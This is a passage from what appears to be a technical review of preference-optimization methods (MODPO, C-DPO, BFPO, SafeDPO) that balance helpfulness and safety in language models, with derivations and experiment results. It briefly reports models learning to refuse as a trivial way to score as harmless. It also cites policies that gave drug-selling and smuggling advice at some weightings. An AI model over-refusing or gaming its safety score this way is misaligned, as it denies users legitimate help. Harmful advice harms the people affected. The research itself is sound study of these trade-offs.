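This is the problem behind DPO with a weighted sum in place of the single reward. For the best policy π, the same steps as before give

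w_1·r_1 + … + w_n·r_n = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x)

To continue as DPO does, one would need labels that reflect the weighted sum. Annotators who judge each objective separately don't produce such labels, and every new set of weights would require a new set. MODPO instead takes the labels for one objective, k. Under the Bradley–Terry model these depend only on r_k, so the next step is to solve the equation for r_k:

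r_k = (1/w_k) · [ β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x) − the sum of w_i·r_i over the other objectives ]

The labels depend on the difference in r_k between two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both and cancels, as in DPO. What remains is

L_MODPO = −log σ( (β/w_k) · G − (1/w_k) · M )

G is the log-ratio gap, which is log(π/π_ref) for y_w minus log(π/π_ref) for y_l. M is the sum of w_i · [ r_i(x, y_w) − r_i(x, y_l) ] over all the other objectives, which is the weighted lead of y_w over y_l. The true scores r_i are unknown, so M uses estimates from reward models trained beforehand. The margin is M/w_k. If w_k is 1 and the other weights are 0, the margin is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.

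### The two pairs again

Suppose the labels are for helpfulness, the margin covers safety, both weights are 0.5 and β is 0.5. Doubling the objective gives r − c with a KL coefficient of 1, which is the earlier example at λ = 1.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead in helpfulness | +2 | 0 |
| A's lead in safety (−c) | −1 | +1 |
| Weighted sum of the leads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best log-ratio gap (weighted sum / β) | 1 | 1 |
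| Margin (M/w_k) | −1 | +1 |
| Value inside σ | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The trained policy favours A by the same amount in both pairs, so only the margin makes the values inside the loss differ. Those values are 2 and 0, the two helpfulness leads. They match the labels, since helpfulness annotators would choose A 88% of the time in pair 1 and 50% in pair 2.

Pair 2 also shows how the policy learns from the margin that A is safer, even though the labels contain no information about safety. Annotators judging helpfulness choose A and B equally often, so plain DPO would leave the two at the reference policy's odds. With the margin, a log-ratio gap of 0 puts −1 inside the sigmoid, which gives a predicted 27% chance that annotators choose A. They choose it half the time, so training raises A's probability relative to B's until the prediction reaches 50%, at a gap of 1. In pair 1, DPO on the helpfulness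 labels alone would push the gap to 4, but MODPO's margin stops it at 1 because A is more harmful.

Zhou and colleagues use the same effect when an application has reward models but no preference labels. They label the pairs at random and put every objective into the margin, so all the information about the objectives comes from the reward models.

### A reward model without a critic

The loss uses scores only for complete responses already in the dataset, so training requires no critic and the policy generates no new text. The margin models stay fixed, so a developer can train or download them once and reuse them for every set of weights.

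MODPO therefore needs no critic, but it still needs a reward model. With two objectives, it uses one scoring model, while Safe RLHF uses two. If the labels are for helpfulness, MODPO doesn't train a helpfulness model. Helpfulness is represented separately only in the labels, and the policy blends it with the other objective.

The margin model can take several forms. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained a second language model with DPO on harmlessness labels and used its implicit reward as the safety score. The unknown constant in this score cancels in the margin, though the score still lacks the fixed zero of the Safe RLHF cost model. The margin model can also serve as the finished policy for a user who cares only about harmlessness. An ordinary reward model worked about as well, and so did swapping the roles of the two datasets. The code that Zhou, Liu and colleagues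 released also includes a summarization example with a length penalty, which can be computed by counting instead of with a trained model.

The factor 1/w_k corrects for scale. The policy's log-ratios include the difference in r_k between two responses scaled down by w_k, while the labels reflect the full difference. Dividing by w_k restores the full difference, but it also makes the gradient large when w_k is small. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) used a weight of 0.01 for helpfulness, the labelled objective, and 0.99 for safety. The loss would have multiplied the log-ratio gap by 100β, so they dropped the division to avoid large gradients.

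That change also alters the goal. Without the division, the loss is at its minimum when β · G equals the full helpfulness lead plus 0.99 times the safety lead. If the rest of the loss stayed the same, a policy with recorded weights of 1 to 99 was trained at about 1 to 1. The scale of the scores also matters, since multiplying every safety score by ten gives safety ten times the influence at the same nominal weight. Interpreting recorded weights therefore requires knowing both the exact loss and the scale of the scores.

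Each entry in Saha and colleagues' dataset holds the prompt, the two responses and a safety score for each response. The safety lead for those pairs therefore remains available even if somebody deletes the model that computed it.

### What the final policy identifies

The table suggests that the trained policy does not contain enough information to separate the objectives. A short proof establishes this for any pair of objectives. Assume that training reached the exact optimum and that somebody has the policy π, the reference π_ref, β and the weights w_h for helpfulness and w_s for safety. From these they can compute

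S(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

which equals the weighted sum of the true scores, up to a constant for each prompt. Now let g(x, y) be any function at all, such as the number of commas in the response, and treat it as a candidate for the safety score. Define a matching helpfulness score:

h(x, y) = ( S(x, y) − w_s · g(x, y) ) / w_h

Then w_h·h + w_s·g = S for every response. The best policy for S is π_ref · exp(S/β), divided by its sum over all responses. Since exp(S/β) = π/π_ref, the product is π, which already sums to 1. Training on h and g would therefore have produced the same policy as training on the true scores. Because g was arbitrary, we cannot rule out any safety score from the policy's probabilities.

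Any scores that lead to this policy must have a weighted sum equal to S, again up to a constant for each prompt. The policy therefore determines the weighted sum but not the individual scores. If β and the weights are also unknown, the policy determines only the ratio of the weighted sum to β.

Zhou and colleagues use the same algebra for a different purpose. They prove that the implicit reward can still represent any reward after an arbitrary function is subtracted from it, so the margin does not restrict what MODPO can learn. The proof above also concerns only probabilities, so it does not rule out that a person who reads the responses can see that one of them is a recipe for poison.

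With the margin model and the weights in an archive, g is no longer free, and the missing objective follows:

helpfulness lead = ( β · G − w_s · safety lead ) / w_h

For pair 1 this gives (0.5 + 0.5)/0.5 = 2, and for pair 2 it gives (0.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0. With n objectives, the n − 1 margin models leave one objective unknown. If one of those models is also lost, only a weighted sum of the two missing objectives can be recovered.

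The archive has to contain the margin model that was actually used, including its mistakes. Suppose this model estimated A's safety lead in pair 1 as −2 when the true lead was −1. The margin would be −2, and the loss would reach its minimum at a log-ratio gap of 0. Using the same faulty model in the formula gives the correct helpfulness lead, (0 + 1)/0.5 = 2. Using a newer, more accurate safety model would give an incorrect lead of (0 + 0.5)/0.5 = 1.

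Incomplete training causes errors that do not cancel, and the formula divides them by w_h. If the gap is off by 0.2, the recovered lead is off by 0.2 when w_h is 0.5 but by 2 when w_h is 0.05. The policy's log-ratios may also be poor estimates on text unlike the training pairs.

A developer who has lost the margin model may still be able to recover the original leads from a second policy, since MODPO users often train several at different weights. At weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, the ideal log-ratio gaps are 2.8 for pair 1 and 0.4 for pair 2. Each pair then has two sums with different known weights, which are enough to solve for its original leads. Methods that train on one objective at a time can allow a similar recovery from saved checkpoints.

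### The original experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on safety and long-form question answering. For safety, they started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of provocative prompts with separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. For question answering, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions using Wikipedia passages. The data for this task included overall human preferences and annotations of irrelevant, false or missing content. Public reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness supplied the margins, one at a time.

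The safety task had two versions. In the synthetic version, a public reward model and cost model relabelled every pair, and the same two models scored the trained policies. Because these models define the ground-truth preferences, the evaluation is exact. The other version kept the original human labels and used GPT-4 to judge harmlessness and GPT-3.5 to judge helpfulness.

Zhou and colleagues trained models with each method at several weights, six for safety and four for question answering, and plotted one objective against the other. The models that no other model beats on both objectives form the method's front, and a better method has a front further out. In the safety task, they compared MODPO with MORLHF and two simpler extensions of DPO.

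DPO soups trains one model with DPO on each dataset and then averages the two models' parameters, using the objective weights. No formula links the averaged parameters to the weighted sum of rewards. But if the developer saves both original models, the method has an advantage for provenance, because each model's implicit reward reflects a single objective.

DPO loss weighting mixes the two datasets and minimizes a weighted sum of the two DPO losses. This averages the annotators' choice probabilities, whereas MODPO averages the scores behind them. In pair 1, annotators would choose A 88% of the time for helpfulness and 27% of the time for safety. If both datasets contain the pair, the best prediction at equal weights is the average, 57%, which corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 0.60. In pair 2, the average of 50% and 73% corresponds to a gap of 0.94. The ideal policy for the weighted sum of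 scores has a gap of 1 in both pairs, so loss weighting would not learn it even with perfect data.

With synthetic feedback, MODPO's front was consistently better than those of DPO soups and loss weighting, and at least as good as MORLHF's. MODPO did better than MORLHF on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models trained with reinforcement learning easily learn to refuse, which is a trivial way to be harmless. At β = 0.5, MODPO's lead was larger, but it also moved somewhat further from the reference policy. With human labels, its front was again better than MORLHF's.

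MODPO also led on question answering, especially when the second objective was relevance or factuality. The reward models for those two objectives give only +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, which may have made reinforcement learning noisier. In a test with three objectives, MODPO's lead was large.

Training one safety model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF. Training one question-answering model took 9.4 and 34.0 hours, respectively. Tracing the safety front by training a model at each of six weights would take about 24 GPU hours with MODPO, instead of 83 with MORLHF.

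These experiments don't test separate critics. The MORLHF baseline adds the rewards together before passing them to PPO, so any critic it has predicts the blend. Unlike Safe RLHF, it also uses fixed weights and sets no limit on cost. The experiments compare a blended reward in reinforcement learning with a blended reward in a classification loss. MODPO uses fewer GPU hours both because it has no critic and because it doesn't generate new responses during training.

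### MODPO as a baseline

Later researchers have used MODPO both as a tool and as a baseline. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the most informative comparison of MODPO with the simpler DPO variants. They ran the official MODPO code with equal weights on a Llama 3 model, using one dataset for safety and one for helpfulness. A classifier judged whether answers to harmful requests were harmless, and a language model judged helpfulness on ordinary requests.

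| Method | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on the mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| DPO soups | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MODPO beat DPO soups and plain DPO on both measures, which matches the original results, this time on a newer model. The two methods at the bottom of the table, MO-ODPO and MORA, are far ahead on harmlessness, but both learn from data that MODPO did not have. MO-ODPO, a multi-objective form of online DPO, has the policy write new responses during training and ranks them with reward models. MORA, Huang and colleagues' own method, rewrites the training prompts so that each contains both a harmless and a harmful request. The table also includes only one set of weights for MODPO, and a higher weight on safety might have traded some of its helpfulness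 for harmlessness.

Other comparisons are less favourable. *AMoPO* (2025), which proposes a method without reward models, compared scores on several dimensions of quality and concluded that MODPO was no better than SimPO, a single-objective relative of DPO, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026), a method that intervenes in the model during generation, with no additional training, matched or beat MODPO on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

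Saha and colleagues used MODPO on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, after removing the models' existing safety training. Automated evaluators scored the models' own responses to attack prompts, and those scores supplied both the helpfulness labels and the safety margins. The resulting models were about 17% safer on attack prompts than models trained with MODPO on a human-labelled dataset up to eleven times larger. Since both groups of models were trained with MODPO but on different data, the result is evidence that the source of the labels and margins matters a great deal.

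All these evaluations rely on automatic judges, as did those of Zhou and colleagues, who list this as a limitation. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) also recruited clinicians. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to answer people seeking mental-health support, using labels for empathy and a margin for safety, weighted equally. GPT-5, playing patients whose profiles came from a survey, compared the models on 600 questions. DPO on empathy alone won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy but 47.8% on safety. MODPO won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety, and DPO soups won 52.5% and 58.4%.

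Six of the clinicians compared answers from a later MODPO model, trained on six objectives, with those of the untrained model on 100 questions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the MODPO model on every criterion, but their agreement with one another was low: 0.18 for safety and 0.05 for overall preference, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did not compare MODPO with any other training method. In GPT-5's evaluation, the six-objective model's advantage in safety over the untrained model was no longer statistically significant, which Beikzadeh and colleagues attribute to spreading the training signal over more objectives.

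### One run for each set of weights

Each MODPO policy is trained for one fixed set of objective weights, so every new trade-off requires another training run. With weights in steps of 0.2, two objectives need 6 runs, three need 21 and six need 252. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) contrasts this with methods that train once per objective and combine the results, as DPO soups does, and with methods that train a single model that takes the objective weights as input.

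MO-ODPO is in the last group and puts the weights in the prompt. Such a model could in principle preserve more information about the separate objectives than a MODPO policy, because anyone could set the weights to 1 and 0, then to 0 and 1, and read off an implicit reward for each objective. This works only if the model follows the weights closely. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, found that MO-ODPO's responses under different weights earned heavily overlapping rewards. They added a loss term that makes a response more probable under the weights that produced it than under others. On a safety task with Alpaca-7B, this raised hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of trade-offs a front covers, from 1.54 to 2.70. The term also changes the log-ratios directly, so they no longer equal the weighted sum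 divided by β, even after ideal training.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may not combine linearly. Suppose three answers score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for helpfulness and safety. Many users would choose the third, but no weighted sum ranks it first. At equal weights it scores 4 and the others score 5, and unequal weights raise one of the others above 5. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) describes the general problem that linear weights can find only the convex part of a front. Tchebycheff scalarization instead minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score, and it can reach the whole front. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights, it would choose (4, 4). But the maximum it minimizes is not smooth, which makes gradient-based training slow. The MODPO derivation also requires a sum, because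 it isolates r_k by subtracting the other terms.

A weighted sum also sets no limit on harm, because enough helpfulness can outweigh any safety score. Zhou and colleagues show a model's answers to a user who asks how to sell drugs. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model refuses. With 0.6 on harmlessness and 0.4 on helpfulness, it says it cannot teach this because it would be illegal, then recommends researching which drugs are in demand locally.

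## C-DPO, BFPO and SafeDPO: safety written into the preference labels

MODPO leaves the annotators' helpfulness labels unchanged and corrects for safety inside the loss. A developer can also make the correction earlier, in the data, by changing which response in a pair counts as preferred, or by how much. Training then uses DPO or a close relative of it and needs no critic. The loss receives only one label per pair, so any information the label omits is discarded before training starts.

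### C-DPO: relabelling by a weighted score

Constrained DPO (C-DPO) addresses the same problem as Safe RLHF, with the same limit on average cost. For any fixed λ, DPO would find the best policy if the labels reflected the combined score r − λc, but annotators don't supply such labels. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore generate the labels and adjust λ in a loop:

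1. A reward model and a cost model score every response in the dataset once.
2. For the current λ, the program computes r − λc for both responses in each pair and marks the higher one as preferred.
3. Ordinary DPO trains a policy on the new labels.
4. The policy writes answers to a sample of prompts, and the cost model scores them. The program then sets λ_new = λ + α · (average cost − limit) and returns to step 2.

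At the end, the developer keeps the policy with the highest average reward among those within the limit. Liu and colleagues ran this on 15,000 pairs from BeaverTails with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They estimated the average cost from four answers to each of 1,000 prompts. λ started at 0.5 and settled near 0.4.

Step 2 departs from the theory, which requires labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model. At λ = 1, response A would then win 73% of the time in both pairs of the running example. To save computation, Liu and colleagues always let the higher score win, so a lead of 0.01 produces the same label as a lead of 10. When the same response always wins, DPO has no stopping point, because the loss keeps falling as the policy widens the gap between the two responses. How far the policy moves on a pair then depends on β, the length of training and the other pairs, not on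 the size of the lead.

This simplification rules out the recovery from two sums that works for exact scores. Relabelling a pair at different values of λ shows only the value at which its label flips. In pair 1 the combined lead is 2 − λ, so the label changes from A to B at λ = 2, which is the ratio of the reward lead to the cost lead. A pair with leads of 20 and 10 would flip at the same point. In pair 2 the combined lead is λ, so A wins at every positive λ and the labels don't show how much safer it is.

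The working dataset, by contrast, is unusually complete. C-DPO reuses the scores at every λ, so each entry stores the reward and cost of both responses. Anyone with this file can recover the leads of 2 and 1 in pair 1, as accurately as the two models estimated them. These scores survive a C-DPO run only if the developer archives the scored file and not just the last set of labels.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
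|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on reward alone | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

With a cost limit of 0, the policy at λ = 0.4 is the best in the table, since it earns far more reward than Safe RLHF and stays within the limit. But the limit applies only to the average cost, and the costs had a standard deviation of 16.7. When asked how to smuggle goods across a border, this policy explained how to scout a route and conceal the goods, while the policy at λ = 1 discussed licences and customs clearance. The comparison with Safe RLHF is also imperfect, because the Safe RLHF model started from Alpaca-7B instead of Llama 2, and the same reward and cost models were used both to label C-DPO's preference data and to score the results.

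### BFPO: one ranking from two kinds of label

Bi-factorial preference optimization (BFPO) replaces the numerical scores with labels for which response is more helpful and whether each response is safe. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) first ranks all responses on one scale. Safe and helpful responses come first, followed by safe but unhelpful ones, then harmful and unhelpful ones. Harmful but helpful responses rank last, because a detailed guide to obtaining heroin does more damage than a vague remark about it.

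A labelling function turns the ranking into a number for each pair. Let S be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. Then

label = (3/2) · S(more helpful response) − (1/2) · S(less helpful response) − α

A positive label means the more helpful response should win, and a negative label means it should lose. The constant α shifts all the labels, mainly so that pairs of unsafe responses don't get a label of zero.

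| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Label at α = 0 | Label at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | unsafe | 1.5 | 1 |
| safe | safe | 1 | 0.5 |
| unsafe | unsafe | 0 | −0.5 |
| unsafe | safe | −0.5 | −1 |

The loss for each pair is ( G − label/τ )², where G is again the log-ratio gap, here the more helpful response's log-ratio minus the less helpful one's, and τ takes the place of β. This squared form comes from identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that pulls every pair towards the same fixed gap. Unlike the DPO loss, the squared loss has its minimum at a finite gap.

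Zhang and colleagues claim that minimizing this loss is equivalent to RLHF with a particular combined reward:

g(y) = ( p_safe(y) + average safety ) · ( p_help(y) + 1/2 )

Here p_safe is the probability that annotators call the response safe, and p_help is the probability that it beats another response from the same policy on helpfulness. The formula multiplies the two objectives instead of adding them, so helpfulness counts for more in a safe answer. If 80% of the policy's responses to a prompt are safe, the weight on helpfulness is 1.8 for a safe response and 0.8 for an unsafe one.

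The equivalence depends on conditions that training may not meet. The labels average to g if safety and helpfulness are statistically independent among the responses compared. If more helpful responses tend to be less safe, which is the reason to use such a method, the average contains a further term. The theorem also assumes that the responses are sampled from the policy, but in practice the pairs come from public datasets.

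BFPO's labels are better than C-DPO's for provenance. The dataset keeps the responses in order of helpfulness, and each combination of safety labels has its own number, so a reader can recover both safety labels from that number. The trained policy is less informative, and how much it reveals depends on α. When one response is safe and the other is not, the target lead of the safe response is 1.5 − α if it was also the more helpful one and 0.5 + α if it was not. At α = 0 these leads are 1.5 and 0.5, so the policy's target still reflects which response was more helpful. At α = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, both leads are 1, so the target is the same whichever response was more helpful.

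Those experiments started from Mistral 7B and used 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of helpfulness preferences, and 30,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, which has labels for both helpfulness and safety. Zhang and colleagues treated every UltraFeedback response as safe, so half of the safety labels were assumed. AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark, measured helpfulness. Average safety combines the share of harmless answers to harmful prompts with scores on tests of bias, ethics and toxicity.

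| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless answers | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 62.94% | 60.99% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.91% | 76.66% |
| DPO, both datasets | 14.71 | 39.71% | 49.03% |
| IPO, both datasets | 13.15 | 89.76% | 74.09% |
| BFPO, both datasets | 13.33 | 95.24% | 77.16% |

BFPO has the best average safety and is more helpful than every other method except DPO trained on both datasets. Most of its safety advantage over that DPO run also appears with IPO, which uses the squared loss without the labelling function. BFPO also draws equal numbers of pairs from the two datasets in every batch. Without this balancing and with α = 0, BFPO produced 88.76% harmless answers, slightly fewer than IPO, but scored higher for helpfulness, at 15.59. The labelling function alone therefore seems to have improved helpfulness at about the same level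 of safety, while the other two changes raised safety. Restoring the balancing but leaving α at 0, which keeps the distinction between mixed pairs, gave 92.87% harmless answers, about two points below full BFPO.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied BFPO to Zephyr, a chat model already trained with DPO. They used 1,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from it. A classifier labeled the answers for safety and a ranking model labeled them for helpfulness, with no human annotation. The share of harmless answers rose from 62.94% to 88.79%, compared with 74.39% for DPO on the same data.

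### SafeDPO: a reward of minus infinity

SafeDPO uses the same two kinds of label as BFPO but gives safety absolute priority. Dai and colleagues had wanted every response to be safe and settled for a limit on the average cost. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the strict version:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response the policy can give

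They move the constraint into the reward:

r_c(x, y) = r(x, y) if c(x, y) ≤ 0, and −∞ otherwise

The best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r_c/β), as in the derivation of DPO. Since exp(−∞) is 0, every unsafe response gets zero probability, and the safe ones divide the total according to their reference probabilities and rewards. For example, suppose β is 1 and the reference policy has three responses to a prompt. The first is unsafe, with a probability of 50% and a reward of 3. The other two are safe, with probabilities of 30% and 20% and rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy gives the unsafe response 0%, despite its high reward, and the safe ones about 80% and 20%.

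The formula works only if the reference policy has at least some minimum probability δ of answering each prompt safely. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a refusal is always available. They also prove that the infinite penalty is the limit of ordinary finite ones. To keep the total probability of unsafe responses below ε, it is enough to subtract a penalty of

C = (highest reward − lowest reward) + β log( (1 − δ)/δ ) + β log( (1 − ε)/ε )

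With rewards spanning 10 points, β = 0.1, δ = 1% and ε = 0.1%, this comes to 11.15. In theory, a penalty slightly larger than the range of rewards therefore has almost the same effect as an infinite one.

The next step is to find out which labels a judge using r_c would give. Between two safe responses, such a judge chooses by helpfulness as before. Between a safe and an unsafe response, the gap is infinite and the safe one always wins. Between two unsafe responses, the gap is −∞ minus −∞, which is undefined. Kim and colleagues leave these pairs out on the ground that the best policy never produces either response. The result is a rule that anyone can apply to an existing dataset:

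| Response preferred for helpfulness | Other response | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | keeps the pair |
| safe | unsafe | keeps the pair |
| unsafe | safe | swaps the pair, so the safe response is preferred |
| unsafe | unsafe | discards the pair |

Ordinary DPO then runs on the new dataset. SafeDPO needs no reward model, cost model or critic, and no labels for which of two responses is more harmful.

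### What the rule erases

The second and third rows of the table produce identical entries in the new dataset, each with a safe preferred response and an unsafe dispreferred one. The entries do not show whether the safe response was also the more helpful one or whether the rule reversed the annotator's choice.

The running example gives only differences in cost. A is the more harmful response in pair 1 and the less harmful one in pair 2. To apply the rule, we also need to know where the boundary between safe and unsafe falls.

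| Position of the boundary | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses are safe | A preferred 88% of the time | A preferred 50% of the time |
| The boundary lies between them | B always preferred | A always preferred |
| Both responses are unsafe | discarded | discarded |

In the middle row, annotators judging pair 1 many times would choose A 88% of the time. The rule would reverse those labels and keep the other 12%, so every entry would read "B preferred, B safe, A unsafe". The 88% was the evidence that A led by 2 in helpfulness. After the swap, the frequency is 100% for B, and it would be the same if A's lead were 0.2 or 20. In pair 2, the rule would keep half of the labels and reverse half, with the same result.

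The size of the difference in harm is also missing. Costs of −0.1 and +0.1 produce the same entry as costs of −10 and +10. When both responses are safe, the frequencies still reflect how much more helpful one is, but the difference in cost has no effect, so a response far inside the safety boundary gains no advantage over one just inside it.

The new dataset excludes pairs in which both responses are unsafe. If a prompt has no other pair, it drops out of training, even though it produced two harmful answers. The methods would rank such a pair differently. A finite penalty lowers both responses by the same amount, so the more helpful one should still rank higher. BFPO with α = 0.5 should prefer the less helpful one. C-DPO has cost scores, so it can favour the less harmful one.

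Keeping the original file avoids most of these losses, because the rule is deterministic and anyone can compare the two versions. Adding a column that records whether the rule swapped each pair would also let readers recover which response was labeled more helpful. Neither remedy shows how harmful each response is, because SafeDPO never collects that information.

One advantage of the ideal SafeDPO policy over a MODPO policy is that its implicit reward measures only helpfulness among safe responses. If both responses in pair 1 are safe, A leads by 2 in implicit reward, the same as its lead in helpfulness.

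### The margin Δ

SafeDPO has one extra setting, a margin Δ that applies only to pairs of a safe and an unsafe response. For these mixed pairs the loss becomes

−log σ( β · G − Δ )

where G is the log-ratio gap in favour of the safe response. For pairs of safe responses, the loss doesn't change. Kim and colleagues claim that Δ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, which is surprising at first sight, since the margin in MODPO determines which policy is best.

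The claim is correct for the exact optimum. After the swap, the safe response wins every mixed pair, so no label favors a smaller gap G. For any finite Δ, the loss falls as G rises and approaches zero only as G goes to infinity. The optimal policy gives the unsafe response a probability of zero, so its gap is already infinite, and subtracting Δ leaves it infinite.

A real network gives every response some probability, and training stops after a limited number of steps, so Δ can still affect the result. The strength of the update on a mixed pair is proportional to σ(Δ − βG), which starts at 0.5 without a margin and near 1 with a large one. It falls as the gap G grows, but with a margin it doesn't reach 0.5 until G = Δ/β. At the experiments' β of 0.1, that is a gap of 100 for Δ = 10 and 500 for Δ = 50. The training texts had at most 512 tokens, so a gap of 500 is roughly one unit of log-probability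 per token. At Δ = 50, updates from mixed pairs would stay near full strength throughout training, while updates from pairs of safe responses, which teach helpfulness, would weaken as usual.

Kim and colleagues observed a loss of helpfulness at Δ = 50 and explain it similarly: the update becomes a constant push against unsafe responses, which can make a model's text degenerate. They recommend values from 0 to 10. The theorem and the observation are therefore compatible, but the theorem does little to predict the model a developer gets. In practice Δ acts as a trade-off weight, and anyone reconstructing the balance between helpfulness and safety in a SafeDPO run needs to know its value.

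*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same margin by subtracting a finite penalty C from the reward of every unsafe response. It derives the loss for the original helpfulness labels, without swapping or discarding any pairs. The resulting formula is SafeDPO's with C in place of Δ, and also MODPO's with a safe-or-unsafe label as the margin model. On the original labels, however, the size of the penalty does change the optimum. With C = 10 and only A unsafe in pair 1, A trails by 8 points in the ideal implicit reward, and adding back the 10 gives its helpfulness lead of 2. The margin therefore preserves the helpfulness lead that swapping the labels removes.

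One of Kim and colleagues' control experiments in effect tests this version by adding the margin to DPO on the original helpfulness labels. At Δ = 10, only 51.6% of the model's answers were harmless, compared with 97.2% for SafeDPO at the same Δ, although in theory a penalty of 10 should have made unsafe answers very rare. This may be because, when the labelled winner is unsafe, the margin adds 10 inside the sigmoid, which makes the loss almost zero and shrinks the first update to about a ten-thousandth of its normal size. The model then learns almost nothing from the pair, instead of learning to avoid the unsafe response. Pairs of two unsafe responses also remain in the data and still favour the more helpful one. Swapping the labels therefore has a practical benefit, and a developer who does so can keep the original labels in a separate file.

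Nguyen and colleagues swap and discard pairs when they train, because a large C makes their loss numerically unstable. They describe these operations as stand-ins for a large penalty and keep a moderate C as the margin. On a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, C = 30 worked best among values from 5 to 50, and at 40 and above the model lost reward without becoming safer. This is a second case in which the margin affects the trained model without changing the optimum. The exact threshold may not apply to SafeDPO, because the weight their loss gives a pair keeps growing with the margin, while the weight in SafeDPO levels off.

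### SafeDPO against Safe RLHF

Kim and colleagues trained and tested their models on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test entries. All the models below started from the same version of Alpaca-7B, which had already been fine-tuned on this dataset. Separate reward and cost models published by Dai and colleagues' group scored the answers. On the helpfulness scale, the starting model scores 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10.

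| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 10.00 | 37.6% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 0.52 | 75.7% |
| DPO on helpfulness labels, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 9.08 | 49.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 89.0% |
| SafeDPO, Δ = 10 | 4.61 | 96.9% |

The third row is the most useful control. It removes both the pairs that SafeDPO would swap and those it would discard, so it differs from SafeDPO only in the swapped pairs and the margin. SafeDPO already had a high share of harmless answers without the margin (Δ = 0), so the swapped pairs account for most of the difference. The strongest safety signal in the dataset therefore comes from the pairs in which helpfulness and safety conflict, which are the same pairs whose helpfulness labels SafeDPO reverses.

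Human judges found almost no difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. Five annotators rated two answers from each model to 100 test questions.

| Model | Safe answers | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.43 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

With 200 answers per model, a difference of 0.011 in safety is about two answers. The human ratings support the claim that SafeDPO matches Safe RLHF, but they are not firm evidence that it is better.

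The ratings also differ from the automatic scores on the starting model, which the annotators rated the most helpful of the three and the reward model scored the least helpful. Kim and colleagues trace this to two meanings of "helpful". They told their annotators to count an answer that explains how to abuse a pet unnoticed as helpful and harmful, and an answer that declines and suggests ways to calm down as unhelpful and harmless. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the second kind of answer is often labeled "more helpful". Some of the safety objective had therefore entered the helpfulness labels before any method combined the two, so tracing a label's provenance requires the annotators' instructions as well as the label's name.

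The choice of scoring model can even reverse the result. When Kim and colleagues used an earlier pair of public models, closely related to those that guide Safe RLHF's training, Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.3. SafeDPO did better with the independent models in the first table and with GPT-4 as the judge. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that Safe RLHF had over-optimized for its own scoring models. C-DPO's results deserve the same suspicion, because the same two models produced its labels and evaluated its outputs.

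Part of SafeDPO's lead in the automatic scores may be due to a weak baseline. Kim and colleagues cut Safe RLHF's batch size to 8 to fit the available memory, and its results varied more between random seeds than SafeDPO's. Over three seeds, Safe RLHF's average cost was −2.66 (standard error 0.63), while SafeDPO's was −6.23 (standard error 0.13).

The difference in computing time is much clearer. SafeDPO's training took 1,388 seconds. Safe RLHF took about 35,200 seconds including its reward and cost models, or about 25 times as long, mainly because the policy has to generate new answers throughout training. Policy training also requires six networks in Safe RLHF and two in SafeDPO. SafeDPO omits the reward model, the cost model and their critics, which are the networks that represent the objectives separately.

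### Over-refusal

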